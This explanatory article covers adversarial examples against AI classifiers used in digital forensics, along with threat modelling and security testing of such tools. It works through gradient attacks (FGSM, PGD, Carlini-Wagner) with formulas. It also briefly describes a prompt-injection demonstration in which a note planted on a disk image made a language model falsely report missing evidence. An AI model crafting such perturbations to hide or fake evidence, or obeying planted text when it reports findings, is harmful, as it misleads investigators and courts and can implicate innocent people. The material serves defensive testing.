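# Adversarial examples against AI classifiers of criminal evidence, and how security testing finds them

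## What evidence classifiers decide and how an altered file misleads them

In digital forensics, specialists recover data from phones, computers and other devices and interpret it for investigators and courts. Police and forensic laboratories increasingly use machine learning for part of this work. An evidence classifier is a model that gives an item of potential evidence a score or a label, such as "weapon", "same face" or "AI-generated". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, although a person still sees the same content. Security testing of an evidence classifier means making such inputs, within agreed limits, to learn how often and in what way it fails on them.

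Laboratories use these models mainly because seized devices hold more material than examiners can review promptly. Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction and analysis software, says in *How AI and Machine Learning Is Impacting Digital Investigations* that even a few devices can hold hundreds of thousands of photos and hundreds of hours of video. The software performs triage, sorting a large seizure automatically so that examiners look first at the items most likely to matter. Triage also reduces examiners' exposure to abuse images, which *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (Sanna, Regano and colleagues, 2024) gives as a reason for adopting it.

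### From the seized phone to the report

In a hypothetical case, police seize the phone of a suspected handgun seller. It holds 40,000 photos, several years of chats and some video.

An examiner first acquires the data, copying it without changing it. Sanna and colleagues describe two kinds of acquisition. A physical acquisition copies every bit, including deleted data and hidden partitions, while a logical one copies only the files that the operating system can reach. The examiner then uses an algorithm such as SHA-256 to compute a cryptographic hash of the copy, a short code that comes out completely different if even one bit of the data changes. The first copy goes into storage, and the examiner analyses a second. Models are used only after the laboratory has hashed and preserved the original. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, place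 language models at the later stages of examination, analysis and reporting.

Next, the software compares the files with databases of known material, such as Project VIC and the UK's Child Abuse Image Database for child abuse images. This finds only what someone has already catalogued, and Magnet Forensics' *Magnet AXIOM Now Offers Enhanced Integration with Project VIC and Semantics 21* presents AI categorisation as the way to deal with the rest.

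Several current products sort that remainder by content. Since version 7.40, Cellebrite's examination program, Physical Analyzer, has been able to assign images and video frames to categories including drugs, weapons, money, photo ID, nudity, tattoos, hotel rooms and suspected child sexual abuse. The examiner has to select the child sexual abuse category each time. Magnet Forensics' Magnet Axiom includes a module called Magnet.AI, which, according to the company's *Getting Started with Magnet AXIOM Examine*, searches pictures for drugs, weapons, nudity and child abuse material, and identifies chats that contain or suggest grooming or sexual conversation. MOBILedit's *Photo Recognizer* has some narrower categories, separating handguns from long guns, grenades and bladed weapons. In the handgun case, the examiner would open the weapons category first.

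Face matching works on the same pictures. In X-Ways Forensics, which uses a model called Excire Photo AI, an examiner can search for a well-known person by name or select a face to find similar ones. Cellebrite's *AI in Digital Forensics* mentions face similarity search in Pathfinder, another of the company's programs. Genesis, a newer product, works across more types of evidence. In an October release, Cellebrite (2026) reports that Genesis matched an ID card image to a selfie taken in a bedroom, and that the match gave a European police department new leads.

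Suppose the suspect now claims that a video of a sale is AI-generated. Some tools assess authenticity too. Magnet Verify uses an expert system to infer a media file's origin from its technical data. Magnet Forensics (2026) describes a study in which twenty trained examiners and the expert system assessed the same 14 video files, including camera originals, edited files, AI-generated media and files designed to challenge classification. The researchers knew the true origin of every file, which makes this a proper test, but 14 files is a very small sample. Even a system that judged 14 randomly chosen files without a mistake could have a true error rate as high as about 19 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

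Language models summarise and translate chats, reconstruct timelines and draft parts of the report. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish four roles of increasing autonomy, from a front end that turns an examiner's request into tool commands, through triage and interpretation, to an agent that plans and runs a whole analysis with limited oversight. Cellebrite (2026) says that its agentic product, Genesis, reads more than 35 evidence formats and that over 800 users in 300 agencies worked active cases with it during early access.

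### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A label such as "weapon" usually begins as a number. Microsoft's image service, for example, gives adult-content flags a score between zero and one and leaves developers to interpret it. Somebody then has to choose a threshold t, and the tool flags a file x when its score s(x) ≥ t. In one version of Physical Analyzer, examiners can set the threshold themselves with a filter that Cellebrite describes as running from 50 to 90 percent confidence. Such a percentage can be read as the chance that the label is right only if someone has checked the scores against known answers on similar material.

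A missed item is relevant evidence that the classifier fails to flag. A false match is an item or person that it flags or identifies wrongly. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed items. Suppose 100 of the 40,000 photos on the invented phone show a handgun. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier might flag 95 of them, along with 2 percent of the other 39,900, so the examiner gets 5 missed items and 798 false matches. At 0.9, it might flag 70 of the handgun photos and 0.2 percent of the rest. The examiner would then have a much shorter list to review, with about 80 false matches, but it would leave out 30 of the handgun photos.

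Any classifier that leaves some files unflagged can miss important ones, yet Cellebrite tells users that they may occasionally see a false positive "but you will never miss out on the important images". Sanna and colleagues found both false positives and missed images in Magnet.AI without attacking it. The module labelled a picture of grapes as drugs and did not flag some plainly sexual images.

Face comparison uses the same arithmetic. The model converts each face into a list of numbers, measures how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A false match points to the wrong person, which is more serious than mislabelling an object.

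### What makes a file an adversarial example

An attacker needs to move the score across the threshold and nothing more. Let x be the original picture, written as a list of colour values, and f(x) the label that the model gives it. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes of the same length. The result x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

while a person sees the same content in both pictures. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the whole change, and p tells which norm. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that the test allows. Under the maximum norm (p = ∞), the size of δ is the largest change to any single colour value, so ε = 8/255 lets every value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) takes the square root of the summed squares, and so permits a large change to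 a few pixels if the others stay nearly as they were.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use the correct label y in place of f(x) in the condition above. The two versions agree whenever the model labelled the original correctly. Testers should therefore exclude items that the model got wrong in their original form, or they will count those errors as caused by the attack.

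A change too small to notice can alter a classifier's label. Suppose a toy classifier takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of plus or minus 0.001, adds up the products and reports "weapon" if the sum is above zero. A photo of a pistol gives a sum of 3. An attacker shifts every value by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the sum. Together the shifts lower it by about 4.5, to −1.5, so the classifier no longer reports "weapon". Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like a weighted sum for small changes to the input, and a tester who can inspect the model can use its gradients to compute which way to shift each value.

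A perturbation can still mislead a classifier after the altered image has been photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) fed a classifier phone-camera photos of adversarial images, and it still misclassified a large fraction of them.

No formula captures the condition about the human viewer, so a small ε stands in for it, but real attackers may not care about ε. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) collects pictures with which ordinary users fooled *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that decided whether a picture contained a hot dog. One shows a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning and did not try to be subtle. A suspect who does not mind if a photo looks badly retouched can make changes that a small ε rules out, so a tool that passes a test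 at ε = 8/255 has been tested against only one class of alteration.

### Other ways for a classifier to go wrong

An examiner who discovers that a tool mislabelled a file will want to know why, because the fix depends on the cause. The table compares adversarial examples with four other causes.

| Cause | What someone changes | When | Does the hash from the seizure still match? | What an examiner sees on opening the file |
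|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | the file, slightly | before seizure | yes | the true content |
| Ordinary error | nothing | – | yes | the true content |
| Tampering after seizure | the stored evidence | in custody | no | whatever the tamperer left |
| Poisoned training data | the data from which the model learned | before the developer released the model | yes | the true content |
| Prompt injection | text that a language model will read | before seizure | yes | the planted text, unless something hides it |

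An adversarial example is intended to mislead the classifier, while an ordinary error is not. Mistaking grapes for drugs is an ordinary error because nobody arranged the grapes to look like drugs. The same file can be either, depending on intent. If a tool overlooks pistols photographed in poor light, missing one is an ordinary error, but the photo becomes an adversarial example when a suspect who has noticed this weakness uses poor light to exploit it, even without computing any δ.

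Poisoning targets the model instead of the evidence. Raff and colleagues define it as changing the training data so that any model trained on it serves the attacker's goals, for example by inserting a backdoor that a special key in the input activates. This requires access to the training data or the model's weights, which Breitinger and colleagues think a typical suspect does not have.

Prompt injection is text placed in data that a language model reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In a demonstration by the same team, a note planted on a disk image made a small language model report that the case held no pictures classified as rhinoceroses, although it held two. An adversarial example contains no instruction. It also differs from a forged location tag or a staged photograph, which can mislead a person as easily as a model.

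The column on hashes often surprises people who know that laboratories check integrity carefully, but a matching hash shows only that the data has not changed since acquisition. Suppose the handgun seller alters the photos in March and police seize the phone in June. The examiner computes the hash in June, from the altered files. When an expert recomputes it before trial, the two hashes match because nobody has changed the files since June, so the match does not reveal whether they were altered in March.

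Hashing can even help the attacker, because an altered picture has a different cryptographic hash from its original and so will not match the original's hash in a database. An unaltered version may survive in a backup or on a recipient's phone, and comparing the two would reveal the perturbation δ. But an examiner would first have to suspect the file.

### Evidence that nobody opens, and people wrongly implicated

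An alteration that lowers the score removes the photo of the pistol from the weapons category and leaves it among tens of thousands of files that examiners might never open. An alteration can also raise a score or make f(x + δ) equal a label the attacker chose. A harmless picture then appears under "suspected child sexual abuse", or a stranger's face matches a named person. The phone's owner is not the only possible attacker, since Breitinger and colleagues include in their threat model a third party who wants to frame or exonerate someone.

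Makers and researchers answer that a person checks the results. Cellebrite tells investigators to validate every AI-assisted finding against the source evidence, and a New Jersey laboratory director, whom Cellebrite quotes on Genesis, says that his team "still validates everything". These checks protect against one kind of failure, which is a file flagged by mistake. An examiner who opens a flagged picture and sees grapes will discard it, and can tell by looking whether a picture shows objects such as drugs or guns.

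Validation protects much less well against missed items, because it starts from what the tool has flagged. Checking a random sample of the unflagged files helps when the tool has missed many items. If the seller had altered all 100 handgun photos, about 39,200 files would remain unflagged at the 0.5 threshold, and a random sample of 300 would include at least one handgun a little more than half the time. If the phone held only five such photos, all altered, the chance would be about 4 percent. In Cellebrite's 2026 industry survey, more than 70 percent of respondents said they review evidence manually. Manual review is probably the best defence against missed items at present, but triage software is meant to reduce it.

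Opening the file may not settle whether a face match or an authenticity result is correct. Two strangers can look alike, and a reviewer who already knows that the software reported a match is not neutral. Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated result, and to check it less than one's own work, automation bias. Breitinger and colleagues include it in their threat model, but they ran no experiments with examiners, so they cannot say how strong it is in forensic work. Cellebrite's own specialists say that examiners cannot easily recognise AI-generated images and that no single indicator is universal, so an examiner who looks at an image cannot confidently overrule the detector.

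### Whether it has happened in a criminal case

As of October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed criminal case on the public record of a deliberate adversarial example against an evidence classifier. The research literature treats the threat as a future one. Breitinger and colleagues write about closing a gap in the study of attacks on generative models "before these attacks reach casework".

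Few researchers have studied adversarial examples in forensics. In *SoK*, Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 publications on anti-forensics, the practice of obstructing forensic analysis, and found three that dealt with adversarial examples. Their literature search ended in July 2024. They call the risk "greatly underestimated" given how many laboratories now use classifiers for abuse material, but they base this judgement on exposure, not on a count of incidents.

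Criminals have deceived machine learning systems in other settings, but none of the eleven cases in the *Case Studies Page*, an early catalogue of attacks, involves an adversarial example planted in criminal evidence. The cases cover malware detectors, translation services and face identification, among other systems. One concerns Clearview AI, whose face-matching tool police use in investigations, but the catalogue calls that case a misconfiguration. The closest is a tax fraud, also described in Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, that used generated video at a login rather than a perturbed file among seized evidence. The fraudsters turned still photos of victims into videos with blinking eyes, fed them to a face check through a virtual camera app, and used the resulting access to send invoices to supposed clients.

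This record may mean that the attack is rare because it is seldom worth the trouble. Raff and colleagues make a similar argument about business in general, where they consider many threats too unlikely to justify the cost of a hardened model. A suspect who wants to hide photos can encrypt or delete them with far less skill. Yet Raff and colleagues also expect more attacks on models used on people who have a motive to deceive them, and a criminal suspect plainly has one. A successful attack would also leave very little evidence, since the altered photo would remain unopened in an archive with a valid hash. To confirm a case, investigators would probably need to find the unaltered original, or the software that made the perturbation, on another of the suspect's devices.

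## Deciding who could alter the evidence and what they would know

Testers have no confirmed attack on an evidence classifier to copy, so they have to work out which attacks are plausible. They usually do this by writing a threat model, which states who might attack and what their aim, knowledge, access and timing would be. Without one, a tester may spend weeks on an attack that no suspect could carry out, or overlook one that needs only photo-editing software.

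*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) recommends modelling the whole system around a classifier, because real attackers have goals beyond evading a model. The handgun seller in the invented case wants to avoid a conviction. Keeping the pistol photos out of the weapons category achieves little if the seller discusses the sales in chats on the same phone, or if a buyer has kept copies of the photos.

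### Attackers and their aims

Breitinger and colleagues consider attacks by the suspect, an accomplice, or a third party who wants to frame or exonerate someone. All three would normally act before seizure, although an accomplice who shares a cloud folder with the suspect may be able to act until police obtain the online account.

An insider at the laboratory or the developer could also change evidence in custody, poison the training data, or tell a suspect which product and version the police use. Breitinger and colleagues leave bribed examiners, compromised software and poisoned training data outside their study. A laboratory still needs access controls and hash checks against most of what insiders could do, but the leaked version number matters most for an adversarial test.

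The team adapts five aims from older research on obstructing investigations. Suppression keeps true evidence from the examiner, for example by making a photo of a pistol score below the classifier's threshold. Fabrication creates false evidence, such as an AI-generated picture that an authenticity detector classifies as genuine. Misattribution links an act to the wrong person, which could happen if an altered face causes a false match in a face-matching tool. Disruption slows or breaks the analysis, and discrediting gives a court reason to distrust the tool.

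Suppressing the evidence is much harder than some of the other aims because the seller must hide nearly every photo. One flagged pistol will send the examiner looking for more. Suppose an alteration has a 90 percent chance of hiding each photo, independently of the others. If the phone holds five pistol photos, the classifier will miss all five about 59 percent of the time. If it holds 100, the chance of missing them all is about 3 in 100,000. Similar photos tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance would be higher, but it would still fall as the number of photos grew.

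An attacker who wants to disrupt the review can succeed with far less precision. In the earlier example, the examiner had 893 flagged pictures to review at the 0.5 threshold. Planting 5,000 harmless pictures that the classifier scores as weapons would lengthen the list to 5,893. One absurd mistake may be enough to discredit the tool. Schneider and colleagues note that a known vulnerability can undermine trust in a tool's results even if nobody exploits it.

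Fabrication usually leaves traces. In experiments by Schneider and colleagues, students and professionals tried to falsify browser and memory data without being noticed. They found it difficult because each change created inconsistencies that they then had to correct. Perturbing a photo avoids much of this difficulty because the photo's visible content still agrees with everything else on the phone, though the edit may change the file's date or camera data.

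### One attempt, made blind

Most suspects have to alter their files before seizure, get only one attempt, and never see the score that the laboratory's tool assigns. An attacker on the open internet has a much easier task. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) imagine someone who wants a synthetic profile picture to pass a website's detector. Even if the detector catches 90 percent of such pictures, the person can keep uploading different ones until one passes, which takes about ten attempts on average.

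Apruzzese and colleagues call a machine learning system "invisible" when its users cannot see its output. Their example is Facebook's spam detection, which combines several layers and does not respond immediately. A suspect knows even less about a forensic tool and may learn what it flagged only from the prosecution's file, if at all.

The laboratory also benefits from evidence being kept for a long time. Carlini and Farid argue that a forger who can react to a released detector has the advantage over hours or days, but that over months or years the defender gains it by eventually learning the forger's techniques and going back to find old fakes. A seller who alters photos in March cannot revise them after the seizure in June, while the laboratory can run a newer release on the same preserved copy two years later. This helps only if somebody reruns the analysis, and the case may be closed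 by then.

### Three levels of knowledge

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- **No knowledge.** The attacker knows only that an investigation might happen.
- **Partial knowledge.** The attacker knows the type of tool or its role, for instance that a model summarises chat logs.
- **Full knowledge.** The attacker knows the specific product, model, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a language model) and workflow.

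The levels of attacker knowledge differ less than they appear to. A vendor ships the same prompts and workflows to every customer, so an attacker with a copy can study them offline. Someone who guesses the right product can therefore come close to full knowledge without access to an investigation. The team sees two limits. The attacker's copy must match the version the police use, and prompts probably change between releases. An attacker who cannot guess the product needs an attack that works on several.

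This argument is about language models, but it extends fairly naturally to image classifiers, because customers who install the same release presumably receive the same model. The attacker would first have to obtain a copy, which may be difficult if the vendor sells only to agencies. The examiner's choice of threshold adds little protection, because an attacker who wants to suppress a photo can push its score below the lowest setting the program offers, leaving it unflagged at every setting.

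A person with an installed copy of the product can feed it pictures and read the labels without seeing inside the model, as a tester does in a black-box test. A white-box test uses the model's weights, which are needed to compute gradients. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, describes a similar range of access, from full knowledge of a model's internals to access only to the physical place where it collects data. MITRE adds that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, which makes it difficult to prevent.

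### Anti-forensics and the catalogues of attacks

Investigators dealt with deliberate obstruction long before they used classifiers. In 2006, Harris defined anti-forensics as "any attempts to compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensics process" (quoted by Schneider and colleagues). Harris divided such attempts into destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources and counterfeiting it. That same year, Rogers grouped them by method into hiding data, wiping it, obscuring the trail, and attacking the forensic process or its tools. Conlan and colleagues refined Rogers's scheme in 2016, and their categories include encryption and steganography (concealing data inside other data).

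An adversarial example fits these schemes awkwardly because it hides a photo only from the classifier and also attacks a tool. Breitinger and colleagues deal with this by classifying each manipulation separately for conventional software, the human examiner and the model, as destruction, hiding, obstruction, modification or injection. Pixel perturbations count as modification because the model still processes the picture but reaches a wrong result. In their comparison of hiding places, a perturbation in an image is the only entry that the software, the examiner and the model all fail to notice.

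Schneider and colleagues found no work on obstructing the forensic use of AI beyond the three papers on adversarial examples already mentioned. Only three of the 123 papers addressed developers who test their tools. These counts may somewhat overstate the gap, because the team included only work that explicitly concerned anti-forensics and left out deepfake research that lacked a legal or investigative context. Those criteria could easily exclude a study of how to fool an image detector. Even so, a tester who wants a list of known attacks has to take it from computer security.

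*ATLAS* is the most obvious source. Its July 2026 edition lists 16 tactics, which are the attacker's purposes at different stages, and techniques for achieving them. The handgun seller might begin by searching for published weaknesses and downloading a public model. The next step is crafting adversarial data, for which PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces *ATLAS* entries, lists four methods: optimisation with access to the model, optimisation without it, transfer from another model, and manual modification. The last step is evasion, which MITRE's *Evade AI Model* defines as preventing a model from correctly identifying the contents of data. An attacker can also verify the attack in advance, but only with access to the model or its outputs, so the seller would probably have to skip that step.

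None of the 16 tactics deals specifically with criminal evidence, so a tester still has to decide which techniques a suspect could use. The catalogue's maturity grades help only a little. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define the grade "Feasible" as success in a research or academic setting. PromptRiskDB grades crafting adversarial data as "realized", but that grade covers the technique in general. A successful attack on a malware filter is only weak evidence that a similar attack would work on a classifier of seized photos.

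### The dispute over realism

Breitinger and colleagues write that pixel perturbations "require white-box knowledge a typical suspect lacks", but they did not test this. Carlini and Farid had already argued that secrecy is weak protection, because a defence should hold against an attacker who knows it exists. In their experiment, perturbations made on a classifier they had trained themselves also misled a separate detector, so an attacker does not strictly need white-box access to the target. However, they attacked research detectors of AI-generated images, which are much easier to disturb than ordinary object classifiers, so the result may not carry over to a weapons category.

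Carlini and Farid show what specialists can do, while Breitinger and colleagues judge what a suspect is likely to know. But a suspect may not need specialist knowledge, because one skilled person could write an app that perturbs photos, and thousands of people could run it without understanding it. Similarly, according to Schneider and colleagues, commercial services sell methods of obscuring cryptocurrency transactions. The possibility of such an app seems a better reason to test for perturbations than the skill of any individual suspect.

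Evidence from other fields mostly supports the sceptics. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples. They also examined a sample of phishing pages from about 9,000 on which a security company's detector had been uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a small subset of the rest used tricks known for decades. The sample could not settle the matter, because a highly successful perturbation would make the detector confidently wrong, and the page would not be in the sample. The team writes "we cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

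Their account of a 2021 contest is more useful to a tester. Participants tried to get phishing pages past a closed detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. On network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise treats blind changes, made without gradients or queries, as the most practical attack. Raff and colleagues reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from *ATLAS*, and object that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same with real intent to harm.

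Published success rates for attacks on closed models may also be too high. Researchers have reported fooling image classifiers more than 95 percent of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* attributes part of that success to common experimental mistakes and reports weaker results against real cloud services. A suspect would need a copy of the tool to query it, and could then try random changes and keep the ones that work. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers this a plausible substitute for gradients when attacking malware detectors.

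The sceptics are probably right that a typical suspect will not compute a perturbation, but that does not make the classifier safe. Carlini and Farid think a naive adversary might succeed just by resizing, cropping or recompressing an image. Both views give a tester reason to start with simple edits.

### A threat model for an image-sorting tool

Suppose a laboratory wants to test the program that sorted the handgun seller's photos. Its threat model could fit on one page.

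| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | An offline program scores every picture on a seized phone. Examiners open all pictures that score at least 0.5 for "weapon", and a random 300 of the rest. |
| Failure that matters most | No examiner sees a photo that plainly shows a handgun. |
| Attackers | The suspect, or an accomplice with access to the phone or cloud account. |
| Aims | Mainly suppression; also disruption, by flooding the weapons category. |
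| Knowledge | None; partial (police use some image classifier); or full (the product's name, and a copy of an earlier release). |
| Access and timing | Any change to any picture before acquisition, in one attempt, with no view of the laboratory's results. |
| Limit on changes | A person who opens the picture still recognises its content. The change itself may be visible. |
| Out of scope | Framing, insiders, changes after acquisition, poisoned training data, prompt injection. |
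| Review | At each new release or change of threshold. |

Each level of knowledge calls for a different test. For an attacker with no knowledge, the tester darkens, crops, rotates and recompresses handgun photos or adds stickers to them, choosing the edits before seeing any scores. For partial knowledge, the tester develops perturbations on a surrogate model, which the tester controls and attacks in place of the closed one, then runs the altered pictures through the program once. For full knowledge, the tester experiments freely on the earlier release, then runs the finished pictures through the current one once. If the attack works much less often on the current release, the version change gives some protection. To test separately for disruption, the tester adds several thousand altered harmless pictures and measures how long examiners take to find the handguns.

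The threat model excludes attacks that adjust pictures according to the current release's scores, because no attacker in scope can see those scores. Hash checks detect changes made after acquisition, and asking the developer is a better way to investigate poisoned training data. Prompt injection is relevant only if the program contains a language model. Framing the phone's owner with mislabelled pictures is out of scope because an examiner who opens one will see that it is harmless, and an attacker could simply plant a real photo of a gun instead.

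A white-box test is harder to rule out because the program runs offline. Every customer's copy contains the weights, and a skilled attacker might extract them. The tester could reasonably include one as a worst case, but should report its result separately from the results for the attackers listed on the page.

For a face-matching tool, the laboratory would have to write a different page and list framing an innocent person near the top, because an examiner cannot reliably spot a false match by eye.

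## Making test inputs when the model can be inspected

The developer of an evidence classifier, or a laboratory that trained its own, has the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone else can practise white-box testing on a public research model. The main methods all search for a perturbation δ that moves the score across the threshold. They differ in how long they search and how they measure the size of δ.

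### The gradient of the loss

During training, a developer measures the model's error with a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the model's output for picture x disagrees with the correct label y. The developer then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(x, y), which contains one slope for each colour value in the picture. Slightly raising a value with a positive slope increases the loss, as does slightly lowering one with a negative slope, so the attacker does both. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, finds all the slopes in one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas testing each value separately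 would take thousands of runs of the model.

### Ten thousand small changes

An invented classifier for grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels is simple enough to work out in full. Each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Like the earlier toy classifier, it computes a weighted sum, here with a constant b added. The result is a score called a logit:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, with n = 10,000.

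The classifier converts the logit z into a probability that the picture shows a weapon, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. A photo of a pistol gets a logit of 2.0, or a probability of 0.88.

With the usual loss for a weapon photo, L = −ln p, the slope for pixel i is −(1 − p)wᵢ, which here is about −0.12wᵢ. Each slope has the opposite sign to its weight, so the attacker darkens the pixels that have positive weights and brightens the others. With a budget of ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, moving one pixel by the full 8 steps lowers the logit by only about 0.0003. All 10,000 moves together lower it by

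ε × mean |w| × n = 0.0314 × 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 3.14.

The logit falls from 2.0 to about −1.14 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.24. At a threshold of 0.5, the program no longer flags the pistol. (The sum assumes that no pixel is too close to black or white to move the full 8 steps.)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the same formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They point out that as pictures get larger, the effect on the score can grow in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With the same mean weight, a picture of 200 by 200 pixels would allow a shift of about 12.5. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so their effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels.

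### One step or many

The attack in the example is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. In general form it is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves by the full ε. For a linear classifier like the invented one, no other change within the same limit on each pixel does more damage. For a neural network, this method only approximates the most damaging change, because the slopes vary as the picture changes.

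It often works well anyway. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25 and made one neural network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. This ε is about eight times the 8/255 in the example. People tolerate a change that large in a black-and-white digit but would easily notice it in a photograph. The team also changed the label a network gave an ordinary photo, using an ε of 0.007, which is less than two steps out of 255.

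Projected gradient descent replaces the single step with many small ones. Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the sign step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search from a random point within the budget and then apply

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the tester computes a new gradient at every step. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. If a pixel was originally 120 and ε is 8, it may take any value from 112 to 128. A step of 2 from 127 would give 129, so the projection sets it to 128.

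The extra steps matter most against a model that is hard to fool. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. It classified 87.3 percent of unaltered photos correctly. The one-step fast gradient sign method reduced its accuracy to 56.1 percent, while projected gradient descent reduced it to 50.0 percent with 7 steps and 45.8 percent with 20. A tester who used only the one-step method would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

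The team also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they admit that a rare, much worse perturbation could exist that the search missed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark for judging defences.

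### Searching for the smallest change

With a fixed ε, a tester learns whether a classifier fails within that budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look instead for the smallest change that works on each picture. Their method minimises

‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ),

where f is a penalty that falls to zero once the model gives the wrong label. The constant c balances the two aims. If c is too small, the search keeps the picture almost unchanged and the label stays correct, and if it is too large, the search alters the picture more than it needs to. The method therefore tries a series of values for c and keeps the smallest successful change. It also rewrites each pixel in terms of a new variable so that no value can fall below black or exceed white.

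This takes much more computation. In one comparison, the two researchers tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value, although they report that none of their attacks needed more than a few minutes per image. But the tester gets a distance for every photo and can use those distances to work out what share would fail at any budget.

Which change is smallest depends on the norm used to measure it. Carlini and Wagner built versions of their attack for three norms, and the table compares these norms using the invented pistol photo. The last column gives the change that lowers the photo's logit from 2.0 to 0, assuming that all the weights have the same size and, for L0, that the pixels start at mid-grey.

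| Norm | What it measures | What a limit on it allows in a picture | Change needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any value | faint grain over the whole picture | 5.1 steps out of 255 on every pixel |
| L2 | the square root of the summed squares of all changes | faint changes everywhere, or strong ones in a small area | 2.0 |
| L0 | the number of changed pixels | any change at all to a few pixels, such as a small sticker or a retouched spot | about 400 pixels |

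Two changes that fit the same budget under one norm can differ greatly in size under another. Moving all 10,000 pixels by 8 steps each gives an L2 size of about 3.14. Within that L2 budget, an attacker could instead turn nine pixels from black to white and leave the rest alone.

Carlini and Wagner say that no norm perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person, and they do not recommend one over the others. The threat model for the image-sorting tool permits visible changes, so a laboratory may reasonably test under several norms. An L∞ test would miss an attack in which a suspect covers the pistol's grip with a sticker.

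### Choices that the tester has to make

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are usually harder. Carlini and Wagner tested both kinds on an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photos into 1,000 classes. Of the roughly 89,000 pixels in each picture, they needed to change on average 48 for an untargeted error, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class.

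To test properly whether a suspect could hide a photo from a tool with several categories, the tester should lower the photo's score in every category that examiners open. Targeted and untargeted attacks don't quite fit this goal. An untargeted attack, for example, might move the pistol from "weapon" to "drugs", where an examiner would still see it.

The loss should therefore use the threshold at which the tool flags files. A threshold t on the probability corresponds to a logit of τ = ln(t/(1 − t)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about −1.39 for 0.2. If zₖ is the logit for category k and τₖ is its threshold, the tester minimises the largest value of zₖ(x′) − τₖ across the categories. When that value is negative, the tool does not flag the file in any category. The altered pistol photo has a logit of −1.14, so the tool misses it at a threshold of 0.5 but flags it at 0.2. To evade the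 0.2 threshold, the attacker would need 9 steps per pixel. The tester should aim below the lowest threshold that the tool offers.

This loss works better when written in logits than in probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven formulas for the penalty f. One of them aimed directly at a probability of 0.5 for the target class, and with the hardest targets it found an adversarial example in only 24 to 35 percent of attempts. A formula based on logits succeeded every time. Where a model is very confident, the probability hardly changes as the picture changes, so its gradient is close to zero and the search makes little progress. The logit formula also has a setting, κ, that makes the search continue until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin, which helps if the example must still work after the file is processed further.

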